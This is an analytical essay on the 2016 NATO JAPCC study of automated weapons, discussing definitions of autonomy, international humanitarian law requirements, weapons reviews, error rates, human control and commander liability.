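# The 2016 NATO Joint Air Power Competence Centre study on the law and ethics of automated weapons

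## The study and its distinction between automation and autonomy

Haider and Catarrasi's *Future Unmanned System Technologies* (2016) examines the legal and ethical problems that arise as weapons need less human supervision. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a military think tank in Kalkar, Germany, published it in late 2016. The study's web page is dated November, while JAPCC's annual report gives December as the publication date. Andre Haider, a lieutenant colonel and artillery officer in the German Army, was JAPCC's specialist in unmanned aircraft. His co-author, Maria Beatrice Catarrasi, is Italian.

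JAPCC is what NATO calls a centre of excellence. Member states set up, staff and fund these centres, and NATO accredits them but keeps them outside its chain of command. JAPCC's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) dates its founding to 2005 and describes it as the first centre that NATO accredited. Its sponsoring nations pay about 14,630 euros for each staff officer they pledge, and its 2016 budget was 849,500 euros. At the end of that year, it had filled only 29 of its 58 posts for subject experts. JAPCC's publications carry a disclaimer that they do not represent NATO's opinions or policies. The study is therefore advice to the alliance from a small group of specialists, not a statement of NATO's position.

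### What prompted the study

Haider and Catarrasi start with guns already in service. Phalanx is a computer-controlled, radar-guided, rapid-fire gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, and the US Army uses a land version against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Skyshield is a cannon-based air-defence system from the German company Rheinmetall. The company developed a modified version called Mantis, with six fully automated turrets, for the German armed forces. Once a crew switches on automatic mode, these kinds of guns can fire within seconds of detecting a target.

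Haider and Catarrasi report a common understanding within NATO that lethal weapons should not have autonomous capabilities, and they place these guns almost at that limit. Whether the guns cross it depends on how autonomy is defined. In the wider debate, an autonomous weapon system is usually one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. By that standard, a Phalanx in automatic mode looks autonomous. NATO had no definition of its own. Its 2015 glossary had no entry for autonomy or for an autonomous weapon system, though its entry for an arming delay device mentioned "autonomous munitions" without explaining what they were.

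States also held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The third took place in Geneva from 11 to 15 April 2016, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Sauer, in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), called the CCW the main venue for a debate that had become increasingly prominent on the UN's arms-control agenda since 2013. In 2015, more than 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics signed an open letter warning of an arms race.

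Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that prepares the alliance's future forces, led a multinational project on autonomous systems in 2013 and 2014. Seven nations contributed and Germany observed. By 2016 the command was working on a concept for defending against unmanned autonomous systems. But Haider and Catarrasi write that neither international law nor NATO doctrine addressed the legal and ethical issues that highly automated weapons might raise.

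The study outlines the legal and ethical issues for NATO members and partners that might adopt automated weapons. It first describes the state of automation technology and where it may go, and then proposes a scale of automation. Next it covers the basic principles of international humanitarian law, what those principles require of a highly automated system, and who is responsible if an automated function breaks the law or causes unintended harm. It ends with a brief discussion of ethics and an assessment of what NATO may or may not accept.

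International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties conduct hostilities. The principle of distinction requires them to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. The principle of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The principle of precautions in attack requires all feasible steps to avoid or minimise civilian harm. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state must also check whether a new weapon, or its use, would break international law.

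### The tiers of automation

Haider and Catarrasi propose "a set of levels or tiers of automation/autonomy" as a common baseline for NATO. The study's page on JAPCC's website contains only the introduction, which mentions the tiers but does not list them. The tiers are meant to settle what autonomy is, where it begins and how it differs from automation. An alliance that wants no autonomous capabilities in lethal weapons cannot apply that rule to a particular weapon until it has agreed which capabilities count as autonomous.

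In *Platform Autonomy*, an article in JAPCC's journal, Besser and Göge (2015) show why such a scale is hard to build. They present a model called ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which rates a vehicle on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and the amount of operator interaction it needs. They apply it to two aircraft. A medium-altitude, long-endurance drone flies complex missions slowly, within reach of many air defences, and they put its autonomy on the lower side. A future hypersonic strike missile would fly a simpler mission under a smart autopilot, and they expect its autonomy to be on the higher side. The missile rates higher because nobody has to steer it, not because it exercises more judgement about whom to attack.

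The same article puts cruise missiles under "automation rather than autonomy" because people identify the target and decide to destroy it before launch. Besser and Göge compare the hypersonic mission to today's cruise missile missions, so their two tests lead to different classifications of nearly the same weapon. Anyone who wants a single set of tiers has to choose one of the tests.

A scale of automation levels for the whole alliance would also have to fit ships and ground vehicles. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) records that industries had each defined levels to suit their own needs, and that levels made for cars do not transfer directly to vessels. Caton, in a paper on US policy for autonomous weapons, goes further. He describes autonomy as a function that varies with the mission and with the strategic, operational and tactical context,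 rather than as a fixed property of a system. On that view, a level would describe a particular use of a weapon, so Phalanx would have one level in manual mode and another in automatic mode, which seems right.

### Haider's case against the word "autonomous"

Four years before the study, Haider had proposed a different solution, which was to stop using the word "autonomous". His short JAPCC flyer, *Machines Do Not Think!* (2012), begins with the word's two meanings. The Greek root means having one's own law, and Immanuel Kant defined autonomy as the capacity to deliberate and decide on the basis of a moral law that one gives oneself. Engineers use the word in a much more modest sense. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls a system fully autonomous if it can carry out its assigned mission within set limits, without human intervention, and adapt as the operation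 and its surroundings change.

A car navigation system illustrates the difference between the two meanings of "autonomous". Once the driver enters an address, the device works out the best route for the given preferences, such as the shortest distance or the lowest fuel consumption. It then changes the route without further input if there is a traffic jam or the driver takes a wrong turn. The device meets the engineering definition, but Haider observes that no one would call it autonomous, because most people know only the philosophical sense.

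The confusion is harmless with a navigation device, but he argues that calling an armed aircraft "autonomous" makes the public picture a thinking killing machine from the *Terminator* films, which reduces public acceptance. Since the public is unlikely to change its understanding of the word, he thinks engineers should say "automated" instead, divide automation into several levels, and keep "fully automated" as the top level for the complex systems that people wrongly call autonomous.

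Haider bases this advice about wording on the claim that even a system that appears highly autonomous is only automated, because it is "strictly bound to its given set of rules", however broad or complex those rules are. He adds that a truly autonomous machine, in the Kantian sense, would be responsible for its own decisions. He wants to keep responsibility with people, so he demands that a human authorise any live fire.

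The argument from public acceptance is the weaker part. A new label does not change the weapon, and people who worry about a machine choosing its own targets are not obviously confused. A milder word can also mislead the military. In *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University makes a similar point about the label "remotely operated". If a system with that label can in fact select targets by itself, people may underestimate its potential to engage on its own. "Fully automated" could lead to the same mistake. Besser and Göge share Haider's impatience with the popular reading of "autonomy", but they keep the engineering definition and leave the ethical concerns to political and public discussion.

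The claim about rules deserves more attention because it does not depend on people's fears. It is also compatible with the NIST definition that Haider wants to retire. A navigation device, for example, adapts to a traffic jam by following its rules. The same machine can therefore be fully autonomous in NIST's sense and fully automated in Haider's, so the disagreement about such machines is only about terminology.

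### A machine that learns its rules

The claim is harder to defend for systems that learn from data. To build a weapon that finds tanks in camera images with a neural network, engineers collect labelled pictures and write a training procedure instead of specifying what a tank looks like. The procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the labels. The finished weights determine how the network will classify any new picture, but nobody chose them individually, and in general nobody can tell from them why one shape counts as a tank and another does not.

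Whether this weapon is "bound to its given set of rules" depends on what "given" means. If any program counts as a set of rules, then the network is bound, since the computer only carries out fixed arithmetic on the image. But every other computer is bound in the same way, so on this reading no machine could be autonomous, and the phrase does not distinguish a Phalanx from a weapon with learned target recognition. Both are "fully automated", although testers face very different problems with them.

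If "given" instead means that people wrote the rules and can state them, the learned weapon is not merely automated, because its rule for recognising tanks came from the data. It is not autonomous in Kant's sense either, because people chose its task, its training pictures and the measure of success, and it gives itself no moral law. It therefore fits neither of the only two categories Haider offers.

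The phrase therefore still separates machines from moral agents, which was Haider's main concern and matters for responsibility, but it no longer distinguishes machines from one another. The problem is greater for weapons that continue, or could continue, to learn in use, because the rules they follow a month after deployment may differ from those the testers examined.

The case became practical in February 2025, when Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to strike) that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. Calling it a fully automated system bound to its rules would be defensible under the 2012 proposal, but a commander would learn almost nothing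 from that description about how the weapon will behave.

The proposed vocabulary did not become standard, even at JAPCC. Haider's later article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems in International Humanitarian Law* (2018), uses both "fully automated" and "autonomous". The glossary in JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026) defines "mission-level autonomy" as the ability to perceive the environment and make decisions towards an objective without constant human control, which is close to the NIST sense. NATO's definition of an unmanned aircraft still uses "automated". As Schmidt and Haider report in *The Differences Between Unmanned Aircraft, Drones, Cruise Missiles and Hypersonic Vehicles* (2021), it refers to remote operation "using various levels of automated functions".

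### The multinational guidance of 2014

Two years before the study, the project that Allied Command Transformation led had produced *Policy Guidance Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014). Kuptel and Williams agree with Haider about the literal meaning of autonomy. They write that true autonomy belongs to sentient and intelligent creatures, and that machines show at most "autonomous-like" functions. They would also prefer that people not use the term "autonomous system", but concede that it is already too common to abolish.

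Haider relabels the whole machine, while Kuptel and Williams apply the word "autonomous" only to its individual functions. A drone may navigate or manage its fuel autonomously while a person controls everything else it does. Calling the entire aircraft autonomous leaves unclear which of its possibly millions of functions the speaker means. They compare this to calling a vehicle "radio-enabled", which might have been informative when radios were new.

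They define autonomous functioning as the ability to complete a task without human intervention, through behaviours that arise as programming interacts with the external environment. These behaviours may include problem solving, adaptation to unexpected situations and learning. An automated function also runs without human intervention, but its inputs, rules and outputs are fixed, so its behaviour is deterministic and largely predictable. The two differ in whether the rules can adapt while the function runs. Haider's fully automated category includes both kinds of function.

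This definition handles learning better, since Kuptel and Williams explicitly name it as a mark of autonomous functioning. Systems that stop learning before deployment, as many do, are still a hard case. The tank-finder with frozen weights has fixed rules and gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so under the definition's wording it is automated. But "largely predictable" does not fit it well, because its makers cannot be sure how it will classify a scene unlike those in its training data. The 2014 definition treats determinism and predictability as the same property, which works for a simple rule-based controller but not for a trained network, which can be deterministic and still hard to predict.

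Kuptel and Williams also noted that earlier attempts to describe levels of autonomy, or to separate "autonomous" from "automatic", had produced no consensus. They advised policy makers to concentrate on the level of human control, accountability and the type of decision handed to the machine. Haider and Catarrasi cite this guidance but still set out to define levels. The stated purpose of their scale is to define where autonomy "begins", which assumes that it begins somewhere. This departs from the 2012 flyer, in which every machine stays on the scale of automation and none becomes autonomous.

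Haider and Schmidt later argued in *Defining the Swarm* (2022) that a definition is needed only if it serves a purpose, and that developers, operators and defenders may need different features of the same system defined. This explains much of the disagreement over autonomy. The 2012 wording serves public communication and keeps moral responsibility with people. The 2014 wording helps engineers and testers judge how predictable a function is. The US Department of Defense draws the line elsewhere, at the choice of target. Under its directive, as Just Security explains, a semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon is able and authorised to select and engage targets by itself. This distinction does not depend on whether the software learned its rules or a programmer wrote them.

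For the law of war, it is more useful to examine the choice of target, because the duties of distinction and proportionality concern whom and what to attack. But labelling a weapon manually operated, automated or autonomous does not make its use lawful. In his 2018 article, Haider concludes that international law does not distinguish between them and that each must comply with the same rules.

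## What humanitarian law requires of an automated weapon

### The case that such a weapon may be lawful

Haider and Catarrasi observed in 2016 that international law did not address highly automated weapons. In a 2018 article, Haider argued that this gap does not make autonomous weapons illegal, as some people infer, because a prohibition must be clearly stated to apply. States are still bound by general principles such as humanity and public conscience, which cover whatever the treaties leave out. He concluded that states must judge a new weapon by the same established principles as any other, and that a weapon that meets them "may be perfectly legal".

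If the argument is sound, autonomy alone does not make a weapon illegal, but whether anyone can build an autonomous weapon that meets the law's requirements is still an open question.

IHL has no rule that names autonomous weapons, but states have long regulated weapons that go off without a person choosing the victim. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discusses these precedents in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), and its 2026 edition takes the same position. The ICRC uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon and counts a landmine as a crude example, because nobody intervenes between laying it and the explosion. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

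In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) objects to treating mines and newer weapons alike. A mine waits for its victim, while a loitering munition such as the Israeli Harpy searches an area for enemy radars. Still, the mine treaties show that states can regulate how a weapon finds its target without first agreeing on what autonomy is.

### Clear prohibitions and the Martens clause

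Haider's claim that prohibitions must be clearly stated is supported by the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. But a prohibition can be clear without naming the weapon. Customary law bans any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as IHL requires. It also bans weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. A newly invented weapon that broke these rules would be illegal from the start.

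The Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat at the 1899 Hague peace conference, is repeated in Additional Protocol I. Under the clause, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". At the least, this stops a state from treating a gap in the treaties as permission. Haider accepts that much, since he relies on the same principles to argue that there is no loophole.

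Lawyers disagree about how much further the clause goes. On a cautious reading, it confirms that custom still binds states and helps lawyers interpret unclear rules. On a stronger reading, humanity and public conscience can be enough by themselves to make a weapon unlawful. The stronger reading would leave a gap in Haider's argument, because he mentions humanity and public conscience but tests autonomous weapons only against the bans on certain kinds of weapon and the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. On that reading, a weapon could pass all those tests and still be unlawful if machines that choose whom to kill offend public conscience.

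The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It called the Martens Clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not find a complete ban on nuclear weapons in it. The clause is therefore unlikely to settle the matter for autonomous weapons, especially as there is no agreed way to establish what public conscience dictates. Haider's argument still holds, though he needed to say more about the clause. The ICRC leaves the clause outside the scope of its paper and bases its legal case on the ordinary rules for conducting attacks.

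### Distinction

Haider writes that distinction has become more complex to apply as warfare has changed, and that fighters in today's conflicts may wear no uniform or emblem. When appearance doesn't distinguish them from civilians, their behaviour becomes much more important. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise and analyse a person's behaviour to determine whether that person is taking part in the hostilities. Haider concedes that the answer is not always clear, and asks for extensive testing to prove that the weapon can reliably tell fighters from civilians.

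Applying the legal test takes more than recognising behaviour, as an example from the ICRC shows. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for personal gain keeps his protection from attack. If he steals them to help the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities and loses that protection for as long as he does so. A camera would record the same movements in both cases. A human observer might not know the man's purpose either, but could look for other evidence or hold fire. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian.

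Even if all combatants wore uniforms, an automated weapon would still have to recognize soldiers who are wounded, unconscious or surrendering, because the law protects them too. A sensor may have trouble distinguishing a soldier who is laying down his rifle and raising his hands from one who is about to aim. NATO members also disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, the United States and Canada regard it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium regard it as surrender, so engineers building a weapon for the whole alliance would have no single rule to program.

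Objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, are easier to distinguish because their status rarely changes between the moment a crew switches a weapon on and the moment it fires. This is why a Phalanx that shoots at incoming missiles raises few problems of distinction, however little its crew does. A hotel that temporarily houses troops, or a civilian lorry that carries soldiers to the front, is a lawful target only because of its current use. A weapon that selects lorries by their shape could just as well hit one full of fleeing civilians. For distinction, the kind of target and the surroundings matter more than the level of automation.

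### Proportionality and precautions

Haider describes proportionality as requiring force to be proportionate to the expected military advantage. The treaty rule is narrower, because it counts only a "concrete and direct" advantage and leaves out harm to enemy combatants. Haider suggests that machines might reduce collateral damage, since software can calculate blast and fragmentation almost instantly.

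But he says this benefit depends entirely on distinction. If a weapon correctly calculates that a blast will hit twelve people but mistakes eight farmers among them for fighters, it will report four civilian casualties instead of twelve, however precise its blast model is. Sari adds a legal reason for putting distinction first. The proportionality rule governs attacks on military objectives, so an attacker must verify that the target is one before assessing proportionality.

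Even when identification is reliable, someone must also judge the military advantage, which the ICRC stresses can change with the wider battle even when the objects are identical. Destroying a radar may bring a large advantage on the morning of an air raid and very little a week later. The weapon's sensors cannot measure that advantage, and no common unit exists for comparing it with civilian lives. Haider's point about calculation concerns only the civilian harm.

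Haider says that the duty to take precautions to spare civilians presupposes the other two principles. He extends this duty to developing a weapon, which must be shown to stay within an acceptable failure rate. Most of the treaty's precautions, however, apply to individual attacks. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian, and give effective advance warning where circumstances permit.

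A weapon that performed well in development can still be the wrong choice for a particular attack. The ICRC argues that the law may require a commander to use a different weapon if doing so is feasible and would reduce the danger to civilians by letting a person intervene before the strike. An autonomous weapon's speed does not justify skipping a precaution that a slower weapon would have allowed.

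### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 is the main rule governing weapons development. It requires a state to carry out a legal review when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes it as one of the few rules of IHL that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

The reviewers first look for a specific ban, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They then ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering or severe, lasting damage to the environment, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, so a favourable review does not make every later attack lawful. For example, a weapon suited to the open sea might pass its review and still be illegal to use in a harbour.

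Reviewers can assess an ordinary shell using physics and firing trials. For an autonomous weapon, they must also predict which targets it will select. Haider wants tests that provide enough evidence to "reasonably predict" the weapon's behaviour, and he wants reviewers to treat possible errors as integral to the review. The ICRC sets a stricter condition, that people must be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon does. It argues that a weapon that fails this condition is indiscriminate by nature, and that using it amounts to "blind firing". It expects that many weapons based on machine learning, and some swarms, will not meet the condition.

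The demand for explanation may be too strict. Artillery is lawful even though gunners cannot say where each shell will land, because they know how widely the shells scatter. Testers could likewise measure how often a neural network misidentifies vehicles without being able to explain each mistake. But the comparison holds only while conditions stay the same. A shell's scatter follows stable physical laws, while a network's error rate can jump when the weather, the terrain or an enemy decoy produces images unlike those in its training data. Reviewers most need to know in which conditions the measured error rate stops being valid.

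The ICRC holds that a state must conduct a new review of a weapon whenever learning in the field changes how it selects or engages targets. A weapon that updates itself between missions could therefore need a review before each one.

Article 36 does not bind the United States or Türkiye as a treaty rule, because the United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, and Türkiye did not sign it. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty. The United States has nevertheless reviewed its new weapons since 1974 under its own policy. Each state conducts its own reviews, so two allies can examine the same weapon and reach different conclusions.

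### How good is good enough?

No technology is free of error, so Haider calls for a definition of the acceptable probability of error, but he does not propose a figure. For comparison, he writes that the US Congress set the acceptable failure rate for cluster munitions at less than 1%. Congress's limit in fact covers sales and transfers to other countries. The Pentagon adopted the same figure for its own forces in 2008 and relaxed it in 2017.

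The bigger problem is that the two error rates measure different things. A cluster munition scatters small bombs over an area, and its failure rate, or dud rate, is the share that do not explode. These duds may kill civilians years later. If the rate is 1%, a thousand small bombs leave about ten duds, regardless of who lives nearby. A misidentification occurs when a weapon works mechanically but strikes the wrong person. The number of misidentifications depends on how many civilians the weapon observes, which may be far more than the number of shots it fires.

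The following figures are an illustration and do not describe a real weapon. Among 1,000 people in a town, 20 are combatants and 980 are civilians. A system classifies each group with 99% accuracy. It correctly flags 19.8 combatants on average, which is 99% of 20, and wrongly flags 9.8 civilians, which is 1% of 980. The share of civilians among the people it flags is

9.8 / (9.8 + 19.8) ≈ 33%.

So a third of those flagged are civilians, although the system is wrong about only one person in a hundred. The share changes sharply with the mix of people, even though the accuracy stays at 99%:

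| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 20 | 19.8 | 9.8 | 33% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 83% |

To bring the civilian share down to 1% in the town with 20 combatants, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 4,900. Even if testers saw no mistakes, they would need nearly 15,000 independent trials in conditions resembling the real town to be 95% confident that the error rate was that low.

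The law sets no single probability to compare with these results, and the national manuals Sari cites show that NATO members require different levels of certainty from attackers. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United Kingdom gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. In the illustration, a flagged person has a 67% probability of being a combatant. If the flag were the only evidence, it would meet Norway's standard but would hardly count as reasonable certainty. If the town had ten combatants instead of twenty, the flag would not meet Norway's standard either.

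Sari thinks it is wrong to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. That seems right, and it counts against any universal failure limit. A useful limit would have to state, for a given kind of place and target, the expected share of civilians among those attacked.

Haider also points out that people make mistakes, which suggests human performance as the benchmark. The law does not require perfect results from soldiers, because their duty is to do everything feasible to verify a target. But a measured error rate lets the person who launches the weapon foresee its mistakes. A commander who sends the system from the illustration into that town, with authority to attack everyone it flags, can expect it to attack about ten civilians, whereas a soldier who misjudges a figure in a doorway did not expect to be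 wrong.

### Whether existing law is enough

Haider's tests concern what the weapon can do, whereas the ICRC starts from who must decide. It reads the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions as requiring people to judge each attack in its context, and it holds that they cannot delegate the judgement of lawfulness to a machine. Because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when, the user must make sure, when activating it, that every strike it might carry out will be lawful throughout the area and period in which it is active.

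A user can do that only under tight limits, so the ICRC calls for a binding treaty to impose them. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and within limits on area, duration and number of strikes. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off. The ICRC says most present uses already come close to this, since armed forces mainly aim these weapons at missiles, radars and warships and keep a person watching. Guns like Phalanx would probably remain legal.

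The United Kingdom took the opposite view in 2019. It saw no "clearly articulated empirical evidence" that existing regulation was inadequate, in a statement quoted in Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). A weapon that cannot meet the present standards is already illegal to use, so on this view a new treaty would add little. Jensen also argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but not human judgement, and that a machine may one day do this analysis as well as a person or better. The ICRC can cite a 2019 report in which the CCW's expert group called human judgement "essential" to lawful use, but that wording does not settle whether a person must make every legal assessment.

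Sari further argues that verifying a target means gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what counts as a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object to be hit is one. A Harpy's operators can decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but they cannot confirm that a particular radar is one before anyone has found it, so the weapon has to do that. If the law reserved every such step to people, all autonomous weapons would be unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

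The ICRC can answer Sari's objection for the narrow uses it would permit. If the only vessels in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, a person can know beforehand that anything the weapon strikes will be a lawful target. In areas with both civilian and military objects, the objection succeeds because only the weapon is in a position to check the particular object. But Sari does not conclude that such weapons are ready for use in those areas. He reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot make the value judgements that proportionality requires. The works he cites for this date from 2016 to 2024, so they are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. As alternatives, he proposes sending the sensor data back to a person or programming the weapon to break off its attack when it detects a risk to civilians.

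The British argument is persuasive for weapons that plainly cannot tell soldiers from civilians, since existing law already prohibits their use. It is less persuasive where states read the rules differently, as NATO members do on the white flag and on how certain an attacker must be. A treaty could settle such differences before allies field a weapon together, and could also ban weapons that some states now consider lawful. The ICRC defends its proposed ban on targeting people partly on ethical grounds and partly because of the "significant risk" of violations, but does not claim that every such attack would already be illegal. Haider's argument does not rule out such a ban, because it concerns only what the law prohibits now.

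## Human control and responsibility for unlawful harm

### Haider's two answers on human control

Haider has taken two different positions on whether the law requires a person to approve each use of force. In his 2012 flyer, he gave ethical and legal reasons for requiring a person to authorise live fire. The legal reason was that unmanned systems must follow the same rules as manned ones, which "implies that there is always a human in the loop" to decide whether and how to engage a target. Taken literally, this would forbid the automatic mode of guns such as Phalanx, in which a person is at most on the loop, able to stop the gun but not required to approve each shot.

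The 2016 study begins from NATO policy. Haider and Catarrasi report a common understanding against autonomous lethal weapons, but this is a view about what the alliance should field, and they cite no rule of law for it. In their introduction, they say they will assess what NATO may or may not accept, but they indicate the limit there only by reporting this common understanding. The policy allows the automatic guns, so it is looser than the 2012 rule.

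By 2018, Haider held that a weapon must comply with the law "regardless of the presence or absence of direct human control", and that a weapon without such control may be legal. This view is compatible with an ethical objection, and also with the 2016 policy, because an alliance can refuse a lawful weapon. But it contradicts the legal part of the 2012 position, which the 2018 article does not mention.

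The change probably comes from a different view of technology. In 2012 Haider thought software could not cope with the legal side of combat, which needs an understanding of law and ethics. Six years later he thought it likely that machines would meet the technical requirements "in the not so distant future". If the law requires a human only because software is not good enough, the requirement lapses once the software improves. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) holds that people must keep control to satisfy ethical concerns as well as to comply with the law.

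### Where people decide during targeting

People make many decisions in an attack before anyone approves a shot. As Sari describes NATO's targeting process, staff narrow a pool of possible targets until commanders approve some for attack. Under the 2008 doctrine, NATO's main political body, the North Atlantic Council, sets the strategic goals and approves broad sets of targets, such as enemy supply depots. A joint force commander turns these into military goals. The commander's staff then analyse the goals, develop and validate particular targets, work out which weapons would suit them and assign those weapons. A unit plans and carries out the mission, and the staff assess the results. The staff are supposed to check the law at each step before the attack.

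Every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can change its direct effects. For a sniper, it is when they pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, it is when they can no longer do so. If a commander sends an aircraft to find and destroy tanks on its own, and nobody can recall it, the point of no return is the launch, even if the first tank appears an hour later.

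The person who makes that last decision must be satisfied that the expected effects will be lawful. This requires knowledge of the situation, the weapon, the reliability of the intelligence and what might change before impact. If too much is uncertain, planners can shrink the area, shorten the mission, collect more intelligence, warn civilians or choose another weapon. They can also limit the weapon to targets that look nothing like civilian objects. On this account, a weapon that cannot distinguish tanks from tractors may still be lawful where there are no tractors.

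Merel Ekelhof made a similar argument at an expert meeting in Versoix, Switzerland, in March 2016, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). She used NATO's targeting cycle to argue that people still dominate the process as a whole, even when an existing weapon selects and attacks its target without them. She thought this might not hold for weapons that learn, set their own objectives and draw up their own target lists.

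### A gun, a storm and a passenger aircraft

In an invented case, an automatic gun defends an airbase near a civilian airport against rockets, drones and aircraft. After a warning of attack, the commander switches the gun to automatic mode. A small passenger aircraft leaves its planned route to avoid a storm, and the gun's software classifies it as an attacker. An operator sees the alert and has five seconds to stop the gun. He does not, and the gun shoots the aircraft down.

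The set-up resembles C-RAM, the American base-defence system that uses the land version of Phalanx. Its computer receives constant updates on civilian flight paths and friendly aircraft, and uses them to work out the zones in which the system will fire. A speaker at the ICRC meeting said that C-RAM had caused no reported collateral damage in 11 years. By contrast, speakers said that Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats, and that 2 of 13 engagements by the Patriot missile system in one period had apparently hit friendly forces.

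People could have prevented the shooting at several points:

| Decision | Who takes it | What would have saved the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Commander | Relying on shelters and warnings while the airport is open |
| Type of target | Commander and staff | Limiting automatic mode to objects that move like rockets or shells |
| Place and time | Commander and staff | Keeping the firing zones clear of the airport's approaches and likely diversions |
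| Each engagement | Operator | Stopping the gun, or having to approve any shot at a possible aircraft |

Only the operator's decision comes after the aircraft appears. Limiting the type of target looks like the best safeguard because nobody has to foresee this particular flight, but it leaves the base more exposed to enemy aircraft and drones.

### The objection that nobody chose this target

The commander in this case decided to defend the base. He never decided to fire at this aircraft, and could not have, because it was still on its planned route when he switched the gun on. On Sari's account of target verification, this objection is legal as well as moral, because a commander cannot finish verifying a target or assessing proportionality before the weapon has found it.

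Richard Moyes, of the British campaign group Article 36, raised a related objection at the ICRC meeting. He argued that the law requires human judgement about each attack, so a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. One attack can include several strikes, and a commander might reasonably approve strikes on a group of armoured vehicles in a small area he knows well. But if the vehicles are spread over a much wider area, he knows less about what is around each one, and at some point his approval no longer amounts to a legal assessment. In Moyes's view, when surroundings are equally complex, a larger area or a longer operation reduces control.

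The discussion also left unclear whether switching on an autonomous weapon counts as an attack, or whether only its later use of force does. The answer affects when the commander must assess proportionality and take precautions.

The argument from NATO's targeting cycle has another weakness when applied to guns like this one. Alliance doctrine separates planned targeting from combat engagement, in which a unit responds to enemy action and needs no approval for each attack. The gun's shots would normally count as combat engagement, so the long series of checks on a planned target would not apply to them. Only the limits that the commander and his staff chose in advance would remain.

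Those limits can be enough if the situation stays as they expected. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject a single standard of human control for all weapons and suggest that milder forms might be enough for certain defensive systems. That is reasonable for a gun that fires at rockets over a desert base with closed airspace, but much harder to defend for one beside a working airport.

### The commander's liability

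Haider wrote in 2018 that a commander who wilfully deployed a weapon, knowing in advance that it might act unlawfully, would probably be liable, but that a commander who had sufficient evidence from testing that the weapon could be trusted probably would not be.

Haider's two examples do not cover a third kind of commander, one who did not know about the danger but should have. Suppose technicians at the airbase had reported twice in a month that civilian flight data was reaching the gun late, and the commander had left both reports unread.

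International law has a standard for such negligence. Haider's account of a commander's duties closely follows Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, which requires commanders to act when they are aware of a breach by people under their control. But Article 86 sets the test for a superior's responsibility. It covers superiors who failed to take feasible steps against a subordinate's breach when they knew of it or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), uses the phrase "should have known" for military commanders. Haider's test of actual awareness is narrower than both. The unread reports would probably count under Article 86, since the commander had the information.

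These rules, however, make commanders answer for what their subordinates do, and a gun is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake, he committed no war crime either, so the commander could not be liable as his superior. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander over his own decision to switch on the gun, and would then usually have to prove intent instead of negligence. So the "should have known" standard shows that Haider's test is too narrow for crimes by soldiers, but the standard does not obviously cover mistakes by machines.

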